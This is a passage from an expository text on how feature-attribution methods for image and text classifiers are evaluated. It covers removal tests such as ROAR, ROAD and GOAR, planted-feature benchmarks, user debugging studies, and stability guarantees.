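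When maps are compared with outlines, the map in the second row scores high and the one in the third scores low, even though the third is the one a developer most needs to see. A map can also agree closely with the outline when the model relies on a shortcut inside it. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest. A model that detects the tube would produce a map that highlights an area close to the collapsed lung, but it might fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

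In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux built a system that first located the lungs and then classified the X-ray as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. Its heatmaps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but this agreement didn't rule out bias in the data, which further experiments still showed. The maps unsurprisingly highlighted the lungs, since the first stage had located them.

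Maps that look convincing can also do badly when researchers test them on the model. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highest-scoring parts of chest X-rays and measured the network's prediction score as it kept more of each image. Guided integrated gradients had the largest area under the resulting curve, at 0.735, compared with 0.711 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.683 for a random selection of pixels. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using a network's internal features, scored 0.594, although its maps looked more focused and easier to explain.

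Given this conflict, the paper advises caution about the measure. That is reasonable, because a random selection keeps pixels from all over the X-ray and may preserve its general layout, while a focused map keeps only one area and gives the network an image unlike those it was trained on. But the focused maps could also misidentify what the network uses, and their neat appearance is not evidence that they are correct.

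## Testing whether an explanation found the features the model uses

When the focused X-ray maps scored badly, it was hard to tell whether the maps or the test was wrong, because nobody knows the correct attribution for a trained network. Researchers therefore tend to judge attributions indirectly, with a top-k ablation test or a keep-only test, both of which involve removing features again.

A test that removes features the same way as the explanation method can confirm an error that the removal caused. Suppose a classifier recognises a black dog by its head and does not use the sky. A black patch hardly changes the dark head, so it lowers the probability of "dog" by only 0.20. On the bright sky, the same patch creates a sharp false edge, and the probability falls by 0.35. Occlusion with black patches therefore ranks the sky first. If the top-k ablation test also uses black patches, with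 k = 1, this wrong ranking scores 0.35, higher than the 0.20 for a correct ranking with the head first. No ranking could score higher than occlusion's, because occlusion gives the top rank to the patch that causes the largest fall, and the test measures that same fall.

If the test fills removed regions with grey and the attribution fills them with black, the colours no longer match, but both still create edges. The bias can also hide differences between rankings, and may have done so when Jain and colleagues tested LIME on a ResNet.

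### Retraining after each removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this by retraining the network, so that altered images would no longer be unfamiliar to it. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
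3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the matching test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution.

The first experiment with ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even as uninformative features were removed, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained to be removed.

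The main experiments used ResNet-50 and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap. Testing 18 ways of scoring pixels required 540 altered data sets. When a random 90% of pixels were replaced, a network trained on complete ImageNet photographs classified only 0.5% of the images correctly, but a network retrained on the altered images classified 63.53% correctly, compared with 76.68% on complete photographs. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to prevent most of the original network's loss of accuracy.

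| Method | How it scores pixels | Compared with random scores |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | sensitivity of the output to each pixel | no better |
| integrated gradients | black baseline, 25 steps | no better |
| guided backpropagation | a gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network | no better |
| SmoothGrad | average of 15 attributions, each for a noisy copy of the image | no better |
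| SmoothGrad-Squared | average of the squares of those attributions | much better |
| VarGrad | variance of those attributions | much better |

The first three methods also did no better than a simple edge detector that ignores the network. Hooker and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP.

Squaring a single attribution, without averaging, made the first three methods perform slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so this gain probably came from pixels with large negative scores, which moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The methods' earlier poor results may therefore be partly due to how the test treated negative scores. Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues left unexplained.

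They also tried the reverse test, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and retraining. All the methods scored within a narrow range, so this test was much less useful for telling them apart.

### Redundant features and a different network

Retraining lets a network switch to other evidence. Suppose a model uses a patient's age and ignores the year of birth. A correct attribution ranks age first, so ROAR removes that column. The retrained model gets the same information from the year of birth, accuracy stays the same, and the correct attribution looks useless. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Hooker and colleagues had recognised the problem and recommended repeating the test with different fractions of the features removed, since accuracy should drop sharply once every redundant copy is gone. That drop shows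 when the data no longer contain the information, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one under study. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, but that doesn't always follow. Suppose a COVID-19 detector relies entirely on the letter marking left and right, although the lungs also contain good evidence. Whether the pixels removed are those of the letter, as a correct map would indicate, or those of the lungs, the retrained network can use the remaining evidence, so accuracy doesn't drop much. A map that marks both would score best, even though the original detector doesn't use the lungs.

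ROAR can therefore favour maps that cover everything informative in the picture. In the example images, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels. The original network may have used whole objects, but ROAR alone can't show whether it did.

### How the shape of a mask reveals the class

Retraining creates a further problem because the new network can learn to use the pattern of missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a correct attribution identifies removes the object but leaves a flat patch in its place. The retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the patch, so ROAR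 gives a perfect attribution the worst possible score.

They describe the problem with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Write x′ for the filled image, C for its class and M for the mask. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the filled image gives about the class when the mask is already known. The second is the information the mask gives by itself, and the last is the information the mask would add if the filled image were already known.

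With two equally common classes, the left-or-right problem contains one bit of information:

| Filling | I(x′; C \| M) | I(M; C) | I(M; C \| x′) | Left in the filled image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| undetectable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

Filling the removed pixels with a flat colour makes the mask visible in the image, so the last term is zero and cannot cancel the second. If the filling is undetectable, a retrained network can only guess, which is the correct result once the object has been removed.

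The effect was large on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Random masks contain no information about the class, so this leak may partly explain why several methods did no better than random in ROAR.

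Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the filled pixel has a brightness of 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 90/12 = 110. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise exact averages.

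Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first. They then measured how well different versions of the test agreed, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings and is about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
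| highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| with and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| with and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining made little difference with the new filling, ROAD leaves it out. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

Different versions of a test can agree on an incorrect ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the geometry of the masks still affects ROAD. Blurring an attribution, or replacing each score with the highest score nearby, improved its ROAD result in most comparisons. Neither operation uses new information about the network, so a developer could improve a method's score just by smoothing its maps.

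### Moving the image along the attribution

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution scores the pixels 1, 2 and 0, and another scores them 2, 1 and 0. The first matches the difference between the images, but ROAR gives both the same result, because either of the first two pixels is enough to tell the images apart and accuracy drops only when both are removed. ROAR's result can also change if the same data are expressed in different coordinates.

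GOAR subtracts the attribution from the image at increasing strengths. Subtraction alone leaves unnatural patterns that a retrained network could use to identify the class. To remove them, GOAR adds slight noise and runs a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noisy pictures into realistic ones. It then retrains the network and counts the examples misclassified at the current strength or any weaker one. The count is cumulative because subtracting too much can move the classes past each other, which makes them easy to separate again.

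In a test on artificial data with 64 features, Park and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into a correct attribution. GOAR's result worsened as the noise increased, but ROAR's and ROAD's didn't change. This is weaker evidence against ROAR and ROAD than it seems, because the two classes differed equally in all 64 features. Every feature was therefore equally important, and the noise couldn't make the ranking worse. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels can be reasonable when the aim is to rank them, but maintain that such tests miss differences among the relevant pixels.

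They also used tabular data and simple models whose important features were known, and checked whether attributions that did better on a test overlapped more with those features. Eval-X is a variant of ROAR that trains one additional model on inputs with a random half of their features hidden.

| Data | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Heloc | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
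| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

The negative correlations mean that ROAR and Eval-X tended to score worse attributions higher. GOAR did much better, but the comparison may be biased in its favour. In a logistic regression, one of the simple models used for such references, the gradient of the logit is exactly the list of coefficients, so a plain gradient automatically matches the reference. GOAR also suits gradients because it treats an attribution as a direction in which to move the input, and on the real data sets it ranked the gradient and SmoothGrad highest.

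### Planting a feature that the model must use

A more direct approach is to train models for which the relative importance of features is known in advance. Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* and found that some attribution methods were especially likely to mark unimportant features as important.

A model may ignore a clue added to the data and use the original features instead, so Zhou and colleagues made the original features useless. They collected photographs of similar bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random, so that nothing in the picture predicted its label. They then altered only the photographs that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting the colours. Any network that reliably beat 50% accuracy on new photographs had to be using the alteration.

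They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the region where the alteration could appear:

share = (sum of |score| inside the region) / (sum of |score| over the whole image).

The region counts even in photographs without the alteration, because a network can recognise one label by the absence of a watermark. In that case, a map that marks the empty corner where the watermark would be is correct.

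None of the five methods (SHAP, LIME, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM) came consistently close to a share of 1. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69%. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would give 40%. At those averages, a pixel outside the region gets about 0.30 times the score of a pixel inside it. The maps put a large share of their scores on pixels that had nothing to do with the label. This failure is separate from the one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which concerns predictions of how the output would change near an input.

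The maps usually marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence. During training, the network's rising accuracy meant that it was relying more on the altered region, but for most methods and alterations the share of attribution in that region rose only slightly or erratically. SHAP with watermarks was the clearest exception.

Zhou and colleagues also tested text models on beer reviews. After assigning the labels at random, they changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached more than 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention weights, which some researchers use as attributions. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better on this task. But when only the articles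 in one half of the review predicted the label, one of the two rationale models also selected many articles from the other half. Those articles did not help predict the label, so the selection would have misled anyone reading it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run before using an attribution method on a real model. The developer trains a similar model that must use a known feature, then checks that the method finds it. A successful trial is useful evidence, but only for the kind of feature the developer planted.

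### Birds made of removable parts

Computer graphics can remove an object's parts without leaving a patch. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, the software redraws the scene without it. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has learned to classify them. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of them count as correct.

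Hesse and colleagues measure a part's importance by removing it and recording how much the logit of the correct species changes. They compare the resulting ranking of parts with the explanation's ranking, and also run keep-only and top-k tests on sets of parts.

In a test of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, all were weak at ranking parts of the input by importance, though many identified the right areas. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any of the networks. LIME was about as good at finding the important parts but poor at estimating how important each one was. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another, so a developer can't assume that the best method for one network will be the best for another.

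Removing parts cleanly makes these results more convincing than tests with grey patches, but the reference scores still come from removing one part at a time. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, as in the "or" model, a reasonable attribution that credits both parts can score poorly. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume a simplified model that processes each part separately.

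*XAI-Units* (2025) controls the model as well as the data, pairing data sets with models whose internal workings are known, including models with interacting features. This removes doubt about what the model does, but the models are much simpler than most that developers need to debug.

### Planted bugs, and people looking for them

An explanation that finds the right pixels helps only if somebody notices the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers and examined the attributions in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020).

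| Planted bug | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|
| every bird in front of sky, every dog in front of bamboo | the background received credit |
| 10% of the training labels swapped | maps of a mislabelled image looked much the same as when its label was correct |
| some of the network's weights reset to random values | guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the upper layers were reset |
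| images of a kind the network had not learned | maps often looked like those from a suitable network, although their pixel rankings were mostly unrelated |

The first result is less certain than it appears in the table. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it could use the background. But Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. A map that attributed some of the prediction to the animal could therefore have been correct.

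The scores also depended heavily on the reference map. When the reference attributed the prediction entirely to the background, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that had done best in ROAR, matched it worst, with similarities of 0.063 and 0.075. The other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. When the reference was each method's own attribution for the background without the animal, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98.

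Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and attribution maps, and said whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| no bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
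| relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without a map. The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps, and some participants still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the median recommendation was the same as for the model without a bug. Participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise dog breeds themselves, so people might use the maps differently on an unfamiliar task.

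Debugging is harder still when nobody suspects a particular shortcut. The students who saw the husky and wolf pictures could recognise snow once LIME had highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know what to look for. They tested attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and explanations based on influential training examples. None was effective when the signal was unknown, and signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, were especially difficult to detect. Attributions could also wrongly indicate that a model relied on a planted signal.

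An attribution map shows which region of an image may affect a model's output, but not which property of that region matters. If a detector relied on a slight blur in a hospital's positive X-rays, a correct map could highlight the lungs, and a doctor would probably find that reassuring.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. The two positions can be compatible, because explanations of models with and without a shortcut may differ enough for software to separate them but too subtly for a person looking at one model's maps to notice.

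### Guarantees of stability

Some researchers try to prove that an explanation has a useful property, such as stability, instead of comparing it with a correct answer. An explanation is stable if revealing more of the input never changes the model's label. Suppose an explanation of the review "great fun, never dull" keeps only "great", and the model still calls the review positive. The explanation passes the keep-only test, but it would be unstable if revealing "dull" made the label negative, even if also revealing "never" made it positive again.

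Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, guarantee weaker versions of this property, for example when only a few more features appear. Their method hides features at random, keeping each with probability λ, and averages the classifier's outputs over the random masks. Revealing one more feature matters only in the masks that keep it, so it can change the average probability of any class by at most λ. Revealing r features can take at most λr from the leading class and give at most λr to its nearest rival. The label therefore can't change as long as

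2λr < probability of the leading class − probability of the runner-up.

With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the guarantee covers any three additional features, because 2 × 3/8 = 0.75 is less than the difference between the probabilities, 0.85. It cannot cover four at this λ, however confident the classifier is, because 2 × 4/8 = 1 and the difference cannot exceed 1. A smaller λ covers more features but hides more of each input from the classifier, which tends to make it less accurate. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier rather than the original one.

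Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, consider such guarantees too conservative and replace them with soft stability, the probability that the label survives when a random set of up to r more features appears. Their algorithm estimates this probability by sampling, so it works with any classifier and any attribution method, without averaging. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, N samples give an estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

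N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A sample of 150 is enough when ε and δ are both 0.1, regardless of the number of features. Jin and colleagues also found that mild averaging can improve stability without the large accuracy loss of earlier methods.

The label can still change when soft stability is high. If an explanation hides 50 features, there are 20,875 ways to reveal one, two or three of them. With a soft stability of 0.99, the label could change in about 209 of these cases, and one of them might be the combination that matters to the user.

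Neither guarantee shows that the model used the features in the explanation. An explanation that keeps every feature is always stable, because there is nothing left to reveal. Stability can also result from missingness bias. Suppose a brain-scan classifier predicts "healthy" whenever a scan contains black patches, and also predicts "healthy" for a particular complete scan. Any small set of regions from that scan would be perfectly stable, including a corner with no brain in it.
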